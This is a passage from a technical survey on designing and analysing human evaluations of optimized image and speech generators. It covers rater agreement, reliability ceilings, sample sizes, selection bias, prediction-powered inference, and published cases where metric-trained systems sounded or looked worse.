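Var(Y) comes directly from the data. To estimate the noise, the analyst takes the variance of the individual ratings for each item, divides it by the number of ratings that item received, and averages over all items. Subtracting this average from Var(Y) gives Var(Ŷ). If Var(Y) is 0.5 and the average noise is 0.1, the ceiling is √(0.4 / 0.5), or 0.89.

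Calculating the noise separately for each item accounts for differences in how many ratings clips have and how much listeners disagree about them. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

The square of ρ-Perfect estimates the correlation between the averages from two similar panels. It is lower than the ceiling because both panels are noisy, whereas a perfect predictor has no noise. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that people had rated twice, so to test the method he randomly split the ratings in each of four datasets into halves, calculated the square from one half and compared it with the actual correlation between the halves. The estimated and actual correlations were both 0.80 on BVCC, the 4,974 speech clips that made up UTMOS's main training set, and both 0.28 on SOMOS, which has 20,100 speech clips. When he split the raters instead of the ratings, the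 method slightly underestimated the SOMOS correlation, at 0.26 against 0.30.

These figures imply ceilings of about 0.89 for half of BVCC and 0.53 for half of SOMOS, even though the SOMOS half had about nine ratings per clip and the BVCC half only four. The ceiling can be low even with careful listeners if the items are similar in quality. If the noise variance in each average stays at 0.1 but the real variance between items falls from 0.9 to 0.05, the ceiling drops from 0.95 to 0.58. Neighbouring checkpoints differ little in quality, so their ceiling is low even with an excellent panel.

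Other measures can greatly overestimate reliability. For one set of film ratings, an intraclass correlation was 0.90, while the correlation between the two halves was only 0.73. The difference probably arises because the intraclass correlation assumes the same number of ratings for every film. A resampling method common in speech research gave 0.72 for SOMOS, more than twice the correlation between independent halves. Cumlin attributes this error to overlap between the two sets of ratings that the method compares.

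He then used the ceiling to check a speech predictor, DNSMOS Pro, on 2,500 clips with five ratings each. Dividing the predictor's correlation by the ceiling estimates its correlation with noise-free ratings:

| Clips | DNSMOS Pro | Ceiling | Predictor divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Band-pass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
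| Bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

Noisy ratings explain part of the drop on clean clips and on clips with bursts of distortion, but the last column shows that the predictor is also worse on both kinds of clip. The result for clean clips matters most for optimization, because a modern speech generator produces mostly clean speech. A correlation of 0.873 over a wide range of damaged recordings is little evidence that the predictor can rank such a generator's checkpoints.

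### Agreement in image preference studies

Raters agreed only modestly in early datasets of image preferences. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. Two trained annotators preferred the same picture 65.3% of the time and two of the researchers 71.2%, though the margins of error overlap. The ImageReward model also agreed with an annotator 65.3% of the time, so it predicted an annotator's choice about as well as a second annotator did, but a perfect predictor might have reached 77%.

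Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, had ten annotators rank each group of test images and reported agreement separately for each pair of generators. Agreement ranged from 61.6% to 93.1% and was generally lower when the two generators were closer in quality. It was 65.2% for two successive versions of Stable Diffusion, but 93.1% when one of those versions was compared with a much weaker generator.

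In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (September 2026), Li, Han and colleagues trained image generators to draw coloured shapes exactly as instructed. Three annotators then compared 400 pairs of pictures from before and after training, and could call a tie. When two annotators both picked a winner, they agreed 83.8% of the time. With ties counted as a third answer, agreement was 75.6% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.49. That kappa implies chance agreement of about 52%, compared with 33% if the three answers were equally common, because the annotators mostly preferred the pictures made after training.

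Zhang and colleagues measured split-half agreement on Place Pulse, a collection of votes on pairs of street scenes. They randomly divided the voters on each pair into two groups, compared the groups' majority answers, and repeated this 100 times. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators narrower questions, such as whether a picture contained something the prompt had specified.

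| Study | What the researchers compared | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two annotators | 65.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Two annotators, by pair of generators | 61.6–93.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Two annotators, ties excluded | 83.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Two annotators, ties as an answer | 75.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two half-panels, by attribute | 78.4% (lively) to 86.7% (depressing) |
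| Wang and colleagues | Annotators answering yes-or-no questions | 92% |

This table doesn't show that annotators became more reliable between 2023 and 2026. Excluding ties removes the hardest pairs, and the majority vote of half a panel is less noisy than one person's judgment. Agreement also depends on how much the pictures differ. On Li and colleagues' prompts about coloured shapes, anyone could count the shapes, and the newly trained models won about nine comparisons in ten.

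If noise is the only reason raters disagree, they will agree about 65% of the time on pairs 1.1 JND apart and about 84% on pairs 2 JND apart. The same raters could therefore have produced both Xu and colleagues' figure and Li and colleagues', depending on which pairs they compared.

Wang and colleagues tested how well their training method copes with noisy preferences by reversing 10% of the comparisons at random, a rate they describe as roughly typical of human disagreement. The generator's score on their benchmark fell only from 69.5 to 67.9, still above the 61.3 it scored before training. But if two identical sets of answers each had 10% reversed at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. Lowering agreement to 65% would require reversing about 23% of each set, so the test was too mild to represent close pairs.

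The rating method also affects agreement. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared two ways of judging defects in pictures from 30 prompts. When annotators gave each picture a single rating, their ratings were very far apart for 62.2% of the pictures. When they instead marked the defective regions with a brush, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82, though with so few prompts the true value could be as low as 0.56.

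Filtering can raise the level of agreement in a dataset. *HPSv3* (2025) describes preference choices that 9 to 19 annotators checked, with a threshold of 90% agreement. High agreement in such data partly results from the threshold, and a model that does well on the data may still fail on pairs that people disagree about. Xu and colleagues took their 466 test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers, so the test partly measures how well the model predicts the judgments of people who share the researchers' standards.

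### Noise and differences in taste

None of these statistics shows why raters disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a new checkpoint that produces highly saturated images. This could happen because every rater would choose it six times out of ten, or because 60 raters always choose it and 40 never do. Two randomly chosen raters would agree 52% of the time in both cases, so kappa and alpha can't distinguish them either.

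Repeat ratings can distinguish the two cases. If the same people judge the same pair again, 52% of them will repeat their answer in the first case and 100% in the second. Real panels fall in between. The repeats should come in a later session with the sides swapped, because raters who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

A rater's choices across several prompts also help separate noise from differences in taste. If each rater compares the two checkpoints on 20 prompts and the disagreement is only noise, raters will choose the saturated checkpoint 12 times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so most will choose it between 8 and 16 times. If the disagreement is entirely due to taste, every rater will choose it either 20 times or never.

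When the groups aren't known in advance, the analyst can cluster raters by how similarly they answer. But a clustering algorithm will find groups even in random answers, so the analyst can form the groups using half the prompts and check whether they still differ on the other half. Clustering also requires raters who have judged many of the same pairs, which is rare in online tests where each person sees only a few. Recruiting the groups deliberately is easier. Reymond and colleagues did this to compare psychology students with students of art history and design.

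Rater-bias models handle a different problem, the rater who is harsh or erratic. Li and Bampis (2016), in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, estimated the quality of each video together with each rater's bias and consistency and the ambiguity of the content. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) leaves out the ambiguity. It treats each rating u as

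u = ψ + Δ + υX

where ψ is the item's true quality, Δ is the rater's bias, υ is the rater's inconsistency and X is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst finds the values that make the observed ratings most probable, with the biases set to average zero. The estimate of each item's quality is then a weighted average of the bias-corrected ratings, with weights of 1/υ². A rater who is twice as inconsistent as another counts a quarter as much, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whom to exclude. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Rendered Human Avatar Videos* (2024) used a model of this kind, from ITU's P.910, to analyse ratings of videos in virtual reality.

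However, these models can treat an unusual taste as inconsistency. Suppose every rater gives pictures from an early checkpoint an average of 3. For a saturated later checkpoint, 60% of raters average 4 and 40% average 2. Each rating also has random noise with variance 0.5, and the test uses equal numbers of pictures from each checkpoint. The plain average gives a gain of 0.2 points. The rater-bias model gives about 0.46, more than twice as much, because the minority's ratings lie further from the panel's average and so receive less weight. Analysts should therefore look for groups with different tastes before they fit such a model.

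### What a single label hides

Majority labels discard even more information. If 60% of people like a generator's new style and 40% are repelled by it, the majority of a large enough panel will prefer the new style on every pair. The majority labels would then be the same as if everyone preferred it. A model trained on those labels could predict similar ones with 100% accuracy and still favor a style that repels 40% of users.

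Averages can hide the same split. Suppose six of ten raters give picture A a 5 and the other four give it a 1. The same six give picture B a 3, and the four give it a 4. Both pictures average 3.4, and the majority prefers A. Only the individual ratings show that four people strongly dislike A and nobody strongly dislikes B.

Averaging is still useful because it gives a developer a single figure for choosing a checkpoint, uses every rating, and reduces random errors, making the curve smooth enough to locate a peak. But when tastes differ, averaging also weighs one group's pleasure against another's annoyance, and more precise measurement can't determine what the weights should be.

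A single standard of taste can also override what the user asked for. *Position* (2025) argues that image reward models serve "an imaginary, abstract person" who represents average taste. It gives examples in which the reward model HPSv3 scored conventionally attractive pictures higher than pictures that better matched the user's request. Here the prompt makes the user's preference clear, so the error can't be dismissed as noise in the ratings.

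One alternative is to predict each person's taste separately. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) trained such a predictor on 70,000 personal ratings. Optimizing images with it changed their composition and visual qualities to suit the user, whereas existing methods produced oversaturated, generic pictures. But prediction was still difficult when users strongly disagreed, which is when personalization would be most useful.

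Keeping the full distribution is also difficult in practice. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project that collected judgements of generated images on several criteria and allowed "neutral" as an answer. Its training method needed a single winner for each pair, so the researchers reduced the answers to one label and documented how. In the evaluation, they reported neutral answers as a finding that might call for more discussion or different criteria. *Z-Reward* (2026) trains a reward model to predict the distribution of scores for each picture, but removes the highest and lowest scores first. This protects against careless raters, but on a small panel it would also remove the score of the only person who hated the picture.

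Storing every individual answer takes little effort and lets a study decide later how to summarize them. The study can then plot the average alongside the share of raters who prefer the original generator. If that share grows while the average is still rising, the optimization is making the output better for some raters and worse for others.

### Whose preferences the models learn

Which images a reward model scores highly depends on who supplied its training data. Wu and colleagues employed 57 people to label and check the data for HPS v2. Of these, 37 were between 25 and 35, and none had specialist training in art appreciation. Candidates had to pass a test in which checkers compared the candidates' rankings with their own. Those who disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their choices well. Pick-a-Pic's users were anonymous, so nobody knows how well they represent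 the people who use image generators.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied how reward models treat people in pictures. They left three image generators unchanged and adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward. In one experiment, they used prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". After optimization with ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures that had originally shown Black people as showing White people. With ImageReward, it also labelled more than 39% of the pictures that had originally shown women as showing men.

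In another experiment, optimizing PickScore increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual. The share rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. The researchers also scored matched sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked the images of White people highest.

These results depend on automatic classifiers, which make errors, and adjusting the starting noise isn't the same as fine-tuning a generator. The results also don't prove that the annotators had these preferences. CLIP, which learned from captioned images rather than preference ratings, generally ranked photographs of Black people last. Some of the bias in PickScore and HPS may come from CLIP, their starting point, and the mix of prompts and training images could also contribute.

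Raters who see one picture at a time can miss changes in who a generator draws, just as they can miss a collapse to one style. To notice that it has stopped drawing Black doctors, for example, they need to see sets of pictures from the same prompt and answer a question about who appears in them.

### Agreement on optimized outputs

Researchers usually measure agreement on ordinary outputs from several different generators. No one seems to have published a measurement of how agreement changes as a single generator approaches and passes its peak. It could rise or fall. Near the peak, neighbouring checkpoints are close in quality, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that agreement on such pairs is low. Optimization can also introduce a strong style that people disagree about, even if they agreed about plainer pictures.

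Raters may start to agree again far beyond the peak, because the damage becomes obvious. When Wang and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but image quality began to collapse after about 160 steps, with severe over-saturation. Most raters would probably judge a picture from long after the collapse worse than one from the start. Averaging agreement over all checkpoints would mix these easy comparisons with the hard ones and overstate how reliable the panel is around the peak. A study should therefore report agreement separately for each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, and calculate the ceiling for a judge model on the same pairs.

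High agreement also doesn't prove that the raters are right. All the ceilings assume that raters' errors are independent. If raters all make the same error, agreement rises, and a predictor has to reproduce that error to score perfectly. The people in Mannering and colleagues' experiment tended to rank attractive faces higher even when asked about image fidelity. The more widely raters share that tendency, the more they will agree.

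In Place Pulse, for example, the agreement between the two halves of the panel is good evidence that people share an impression of which streets look safer, but finding out which streets are safer would take crime and accident records. For a generated picture, there is often no such record.

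## How many judgements are needed, and where to spend them

Even when raters share an impression of quality, a study needs enough judgements to distinguish a real decline from chance. The number depends on the claim. Suppose the proxy predicts that people will prefer a late checkpoint to an earlier one in 70% of comparisons, but the panel prefers it in only 52%. The proxy has overstated the gain, but quality may still have risen. To show that quality fell, the study has to show that people prefer the late checkpoint less than half the time. A claim that quality stalled requires ruling out any gain large enough to matter. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of a stall, because a very small study would also fail to find one.

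### The number of independent choices

Let p be the true share of choices that favour the later checkpoint. The number of independent choices needed to tell p from 50% is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, so it detects a true difference of this size four times out of five. Telling a win rate of 45% from 50% takes about 785 choices, and telling 40% from 50% takes about 196. Ruling out a win rate of 55% when the two checkpoints are equally good also takes about 785.

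Many human evaluations are smaller than this. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated the most common design at a 2019 language-processing conference, in which three workers rated 100 items. With typical variation among raters and items, this design could not reliably detect a true difference smaller than a fifth of the rating scale.

The size of the fall depends on how far past the peak the later checkpoint is. On the earlier example curve in JNDs, 3(d − 0.25d²), quality peaks at d = 2:

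| Later checkpoint | Loss since the peak, JND | Share preferring it to the peak | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2.25 | 0.05 | 48.7% | 12,300 |
| d = 2.5 | 0.19 | 45.0% | 780 |
| d = 3 | 0.75 | 30.6% | 52 |

Halving the distance from the peak multiplies the number of judgements needed by about 16, because the loss in quality shrinks to a quarter and the sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the loss. Showing that quality has just begun to fall therefore takes far more judgements than showing that it falls eventually.

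### Prompts, raters and training runs

The formula assumes independent choices, which ten people judging the same two pictures don't provide. If the late checkpoint happened to draw a good bicycle, all ten will tend to prefer it. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten choices per prompt and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the study needs about 2,200 choices instead of 785, spread over 220 prompts. The analyst can estimate ρ from a pilot by labelling each choice "earlier" or "later" and computing the kappa between raters, which roughly equals ρ.

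Adding raters to the same few prompts soon stops helping. With P prompts and N answers in total, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is

√(0.25 · (ρ/P + (1 − ρ)/N))

Only the second term shrinks as more people answer. With ρ = 0.2:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 5.0 |
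| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

Detecting a five-point difference with 80% power requires a standard error of about 1.8 points. A study with 20 prompts can't reach that, however many raters it uses. It would need at least 157 prompts.

The number of raters also limits precision, because one person's answers are correlated. Someone who dislikes saturated colour, for example, will reject the late checkpoint on prompt after prompt. If two answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs at least 79 people, however many prompts each judges. With the 15 observers that BT.500 requires, differences between raters alone would leave a standard error of 4.1 points.

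Published advice seems to conflict on how many ratings to collect per item. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend one. They simulated many small studies from a large set of professional ratings of translations and checked how often a repeat study ranked systems in the same order. For a fixed budget, rating each item once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many items twice. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends more workers per item. But a study can use many raters even with one rating per item, and *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that the total number of raters affects power even when the numbers of documents and judgements stay fixed.

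The best split between items and raters per item also depends on what the study measures. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that adding items helped most when the result was a count of wins, while some other measures benefited from as many as 100 raters per item. For an average win rate between checkpoints, a sensible default is many prompts, many raters and one or two answers per pair of pictures. Riley and colleagues also recommend having the same rater judge every system's output for a given input, and giving all raters equal workloads.

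The analysis also has to account for the grouping of answers by prompt and rater. A clustered bootstrap draws prompts at random with replacement until it has as many as the study used, and draws raters the same way. It keeps the answers that the drawn raters gave to the drawn prompts, counting an answer twice if its prompt or rater was drawn twice, and recalculates the win rate. The spread of win rates over 1,000 repetitions shows the uncertainty.

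In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured what happens if the analyst skips the step for raters. They used 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety, and simulated comparisons of two models with 5,000 ratings. One comparison had a p-value of 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, and 0.045 when they drew whole raters, which preserved each person's rating habits. In another dataset, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures.

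A mixed model handles the same problem with an equation:

Φ⁻¹(P) = μ + a + b + c

Here P is the chance that a particular rater prefers the later checkpoint on a particular prompt in a particular training run. The average preference is μ, and a, b and c are the deviations of that prompt, rater and run. The model treats each kind of deviation as normally distributed and estimates its variance. Quality has fallen if μ is clearly below zero. The estimated variances show whether the next study should add prompts or raters, which the bootstrap doesn't show directly. But the results can be misleading if raters form two distinct groups, so that their deviations are far from normal.

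Neither method can measure variation between training runs if there was only one run. One run is enough for a developer deciding whether to release one particular generator. Showing that a reward or training method causes overoptimization requires more than one, since changing the random seed could move the peak. Suppose the late checkpoint's true win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points. Three runs give a 95% interval of about ±15 points even with unlimited raters and prompts, and ten runs give about ±4. After a few hundred well-spread judgements, another training run may be more useful than a thousand more judgements.

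### Finding the peak

Locating the peak requires several checkpoints, spaced by optimization distance d rather than by training step. They should be spread out rather than clustered around the expected peak, where differences are small. Suppose a developer measures three checkpoints with a standard error of 0.3 JND each and fits the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd). The estimated peak has a standard error of 0.28 if the checkpoints are at d = 1.5, 2 and 2.5, but only 0.05 if they are at 1, 2.5 and 4.

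That precision depends on the formula being right. If quality followed the reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d), with its peak at d = 2, the best-of-n formula fitted to the three widely spaced points would put the peak at 2.38, an error far larger than the apparent uncertainty. It is safer to measure five or more checkpoints on both sides of the expected peak, fit both formulas, and report the range if they disagree. The best-of-n formula also predicts an eventual decline whenever β is positive, even if quality rose at every checkpoint measured, so a peak beyond the last checkpoint is a forecast.

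Many studies report only the highest-scoring checkpoint instead of the full curve, but that score is probably too high. Several checkpoints near a flat peak are almost equally good, and the one that scores highest is likely to have been lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the average bias for equally good candidates with independent errors. The highest score is too high by 1.03 standard errors with 4 candidates and by 1.77 with 16. If the standard error is 2.5 points, these biases are 2.6 and 4.4 points.

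Comparing the last checkpoint with the best earlier one can show a fall in quality where none exists. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2.5 points, the best of the first nine will score 3.7 points higher than the last on average. A standard test on the same data will find the last checkpoint significantly worse about 13% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

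The errors are not always independent. Aouad and colleagues reused the same answers at every n, so their scores tended to rise and fall together, and chance had less influence on which n scored highest. Panels that rate new outputs from each checkpoint don't have this protection.

Using one round of judgements to pick the checkpoint and a second to measure it, with new prompts and preferably new raters, corrects the selection bias. Hu and Tang tested this with language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best on a small test set. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The second round therefore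 needs a large enough sample of its own.

If new judgements are impossible, statistical corrections can help. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) derives valid intervals for the apparent winner from the original data, and extends the method to near-winners. Simpler fixes are less dependable. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that some resampling corrections made the winner look worse than it was. It also found that the bias was worst with small samples, high noise and near-ties, which is the situation around a flat peak.

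The cleanest way to show that quality fell is to compare two checkpoints chosen before the main round. This test assumes nothing about the curve's shape, involves no selection, and uses every judgement to answer one question. The choice of checkpoints still matters, because two on opposite sides of the peak can be equally good. It is safer to choose an earlier checkpoint slightly after the peak than one before it, because quality is already falling by then. The later checkpoint should be far enough out for the loss to be measurable, but within the distance that developers actually reach, because people already expect a generator to collapse eventually.

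The two methods work well in sequence. A pilot with a few hundred answers spread over many checkpoints gives a rough curve, and most of the budget then goes to the chosen pair.

### Combining a judge model with a human sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a model's many scores with a small sample of human ratings. The judge scores a large sample of N outputs. People rate a separate random sample of n outputs, which the judge scores too. If H is a human rating and J a judge score, the estimate of quality is

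(average J over the N outputs) + (average of H − J over the n outputs)

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. The variance of the estimate is

Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 outputs from one checkpoint an average of 3.90. On another 300 outputs, people average 3.52 and the judge 3.88, so the correction is −0.36. Let human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, judge scores 0.7, and the correlation between them be 0.7, which makes Var(H − J) equal to 0.51:

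| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3.90 | 3.89 to 3.91 |
| People alone | 3.52 | 3.41 to 3.63 |
| Combined | 3.54 | 3.46 to 3.62 |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest and the furthest from what people think. The combined estimate is as precise as one from 572 human ratings alone.

A poor judge can make this estimate worse than one from human ratings alone, because the judge's errors add noise to the correction. A later version, PPI++, multiplies every judge score by a weight chosen to minimize the estimate's variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) uses this to work out how many human ratings are needed. If the judge scores many more outputs than people do, that number falls by a fraction about equal to the squared correlation between judge and human scores. A correlation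 of 0.7 reduces it by about half, and a correlation of 0.3 by only 9%.

For comparing two checkpoints, the relevant correlation is between how much more people like the later output for a prompt and how much higher the judge scores it. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this on machine translation. Intervals based on one language-model judge alone contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time, while intervals that combined human ratings with judge scores came close to the intended 95%. Having people rate the two systems on different inputs raised the combined estimate's variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset, so both checkpoints should answer the same prompts. Gao and colleagues also found that the usual test gave too many false alarms with small human samples, and offered a permutation test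 as an alternative.

Disagreement between raters limits how far a judge can reduce the number of choices needed, as it limits a predictor's accuracy. With forced choices near 50% and one answer per prompt, even a perfect judge can reduce the number only by a share equal to the within-prompt correlation. If that correlation is 0.2, the number falls from 785 to about 628. With ten answers per prompt, the same judge reduces it from 2,200 to the same 628. A judge can't remove the noise in individual answers. It mainly makes up for a shortage of prompts, and to do that it has to score outputs from many prompts.

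The correction holds only if the human sample comes from the same distribution as the outputs the judge scores. Two checkpoints have different distributions, and a judge that shares the proxy's errors becomes more biased as optimization proceeds. In the earlier example, the judge's bonus for saturated colour was 0.5 per unit of d. Suppose a developer measures the bias at d = 1 and subtracts the same 0.5 everywhere:

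| d | People's quality | Judge's score | Correction from d = 1 reused | Correction measured anew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 |

Subtracting a constant lowers the judge's curve without moving its peak, which stays at d = 3. Each checkpoint therefore needs its own human sample. A developer could collect fewer ratings by assuming that the bias grows linearly and fitting one line to all the samples, but a sudden change in style would break that assumption.

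People should rate a random sample of outputs from each checkpoint, not the strangest or highest-scoring ones, and the calculation has to allow for clustering here too. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, used face recognition and a sample of human labels to estimate how often Japan's prime minister appeared on television news. Their 67,062 frames came from 2,266 broadcasts, and frames from the same broadcast are much alike. Intervals that treated frames as independent contained the true figure in only 25% to 54% of simulations, while their corrected intervals did so in 93% to 95% in all but one setting. When people labelled 5% of the frames, labelling whole broadcasts nearly doubled the error compared with spreading the labels over all broadcasts. In an image study, the clusters are prompts instead of broadcasts. The method handles only one kind of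 cluster, so a study in which each rater also judges many prompts would have to resample both prompts and raters.

### Choosing pairs as the answers arrive

Choosing which checkpoints to compare can also reduce the number of judgements a study needs. Under Thurstone's model, an answer about two items 2 JND apart gives half as much information about the distance between them as an answer about two equal items, and at 3 JND it gives a fifth. Active sampling estimates every item's quality from the answers so far, then picks the next pair whose answer should improve the estimates most. *Predictive Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (2023) describes two such methods, ASAP and Hybrid-MST. ASAP concentrates on pairs that are close in quality, while Hybrid-MST can switch between choosing the single most informative pair and choosing a set of pairs that links all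 the items.

It matters which checkpoints are compared, because errors accumulate along a chain. If 20 checkpoints are connected only by comparisons between neighbours, each with a standard error of 0.1 JND, the estimated distance from first to last has a standard error of 0.44 JND. Comparing some checkpoints directly with the starting model prevents this build-up.

How many answers can be saved by choosing which pairs to compare depends on the question. A developer with five checkpoints, at d = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the example curve in JNDs, might want to know how far quality falls between d = 2 and d = 3. Asking only about that pair would take about 18% as many answers as spreading them evenly over all ten pairs, for the same precision. No algorithm can save quite that much, because it has to find the important pair first. A study of the whole curve saves less because it needs most of the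 pairs, and a study of two checkpoints saves nothing because there is only one pair.

Ratings can speed up the search for pairs worth comparing. *Strategy for Boosting Pair Comparison and Improving Quality Assessment Accuracy* (2020) starts with ordinary single-item ratings, then uses paired comparisons for items whose order is uncertain or whose quality is similar. *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* (2024) describes other methods, in which people judge some pairs and a model predicts the rest. These methods are risky for a gold standard because the predictions carry the model's errors. A study that uses the predictions should correct them against a random human sample, as it would any other judge's scores.

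Active sampling suits the pilot better than the final test, because an algorithm that keeps sampling close pairs and stops when one looks significant will produce more false positives than the sample-size formula allows for. In the pilot, the algorithm should choose only which checkpoints to compare and draw the prompts at random, because if it searched for informative prompts it could settle on the few where the late checkpoint fails. The final comparison then uses a fixed number of new judgements on the chosen pair of checkpoints.

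## How published image and speech studies hold up

Researchers who have optimized a score for images or speech and then asked people about the results have mostly used a simpler test than this. They save one version of the trained system and have a small panel compare its output with an alternative. The choice of alternative affects what the test can show. For example, if people judge the optimized system worse than a rival, it may still be better than it was before optimization.

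### Good metrics that make bad targets

One of the best designs is in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which predates most of today's perceptual rewards. The researchers trained small networks for four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging images and compressing them. For each task, they first trained one network on absolute error, the average size of the differences between the pixels of the output and those of the original photograph. They then made 11 copies of it and trained each on a different metric, one of which was absolute error, for a total of 44 networks.

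The researchers checked that the training had worked by scoring every network on every metric. In 43 of 44 cases, the network trained on a metric scored best on it. The exception, a deblurring network trained on absolute error, came second, so failed training can't explain a bad picture.

Next, 25 viewers aged 18 to 22 compared the results. They saw the original between two outputs and picked the better output. They had no time limit and could zoom in. The 20 test photographs yielded 4,400 pairs, and at least five viewers judged each pair.

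Most of the metrics ranked the networks quite differently from the viewers. LPIPS and DISTS, which compare features extracted by a deep network, did best. Their rankings correlated with the viewers' at 0.78 to 0.89 on every task except noise removal. None of the other nine metrics got above 0.60 on any task, and with only 11 networks to rank, a correlation below about 0.62 cannot be distinguished from zero.

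Viewers also ranked networks trained on several of the more sophisticated metrics below those trained on absolute error, even though these metrics predict people's ratings of ordinary distorted images well. VSI, for example, had a correlation of about 0.90 with human ratings on a standard collection of such images, the highest of the ten metrics the researchers checked. But networks trained on VSI produced ringing, or ripples along edges. Networks trained on VIF, the measure that makes VMAF reward raised contrast, also increased contrast too much.

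Every network began as a copy of one trained on absolute error, so a network that ranks below the absolute-error network probably got worse during its second stage of training. This inference is approximate because viewers never saw the output of the shared starting network, and the absolute-error network also had a second stage of training.

The test could detect only fairly large differences between metrics. Each pair of metrics received about 100 judgements per job, spread over 20 photographs. If answers about the same photograph have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, and comparing a single pair would reliably detect only a preference of about 69% or more. Fitting all the pairs together helps somewhat. Ding and colleagues found no significant difference between absolute error and the more elaborate MS-SSIM on any job, but a test of this size could easily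 miss a modest one. They tested for significance across photographs instead of individual answers, which avoids most of the problem caused by correlated answers.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers optimized single images, starting from a JPEG-compressed copy of a photograph and adjusting its pixels to bring it closer to the original according to each of 17 metrics. Every metric's score improved substantially, but many of the final images looked worse than the compressed copy. The researchers attribute this to metrics that discard so much information that very different images can get the same perfect score. The experiment measured overoptimization from the true starting point, but the researchers judged the images themselves instead of using a panel.

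### Speech that scores well and sounds worse than noise

The most extreme result from a listening test comes from noise removal. de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained a network to maximize PESQ and nothing else. They used a differentiable copy of PESQ, because the original can't supply gradients. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on squared error, which has no model of hearing in it. The table also gives the scores from POLQA, the official successor to PESQ, and from DNSMOS:

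| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 |
| Network trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 |
| Network trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 |

The network trained on PESQ scored 3.82 on that metric, which would have made it one of the best ever published on this set of recordings. Ten audio experts then rated ten samples from 0 to 100, with the clean recording and the noisy input included unlabelled. They rated the network's output lowest, below the noisy input. The researchers attribute this to high-pitched artifacts, which they had noticed on a quick listen.

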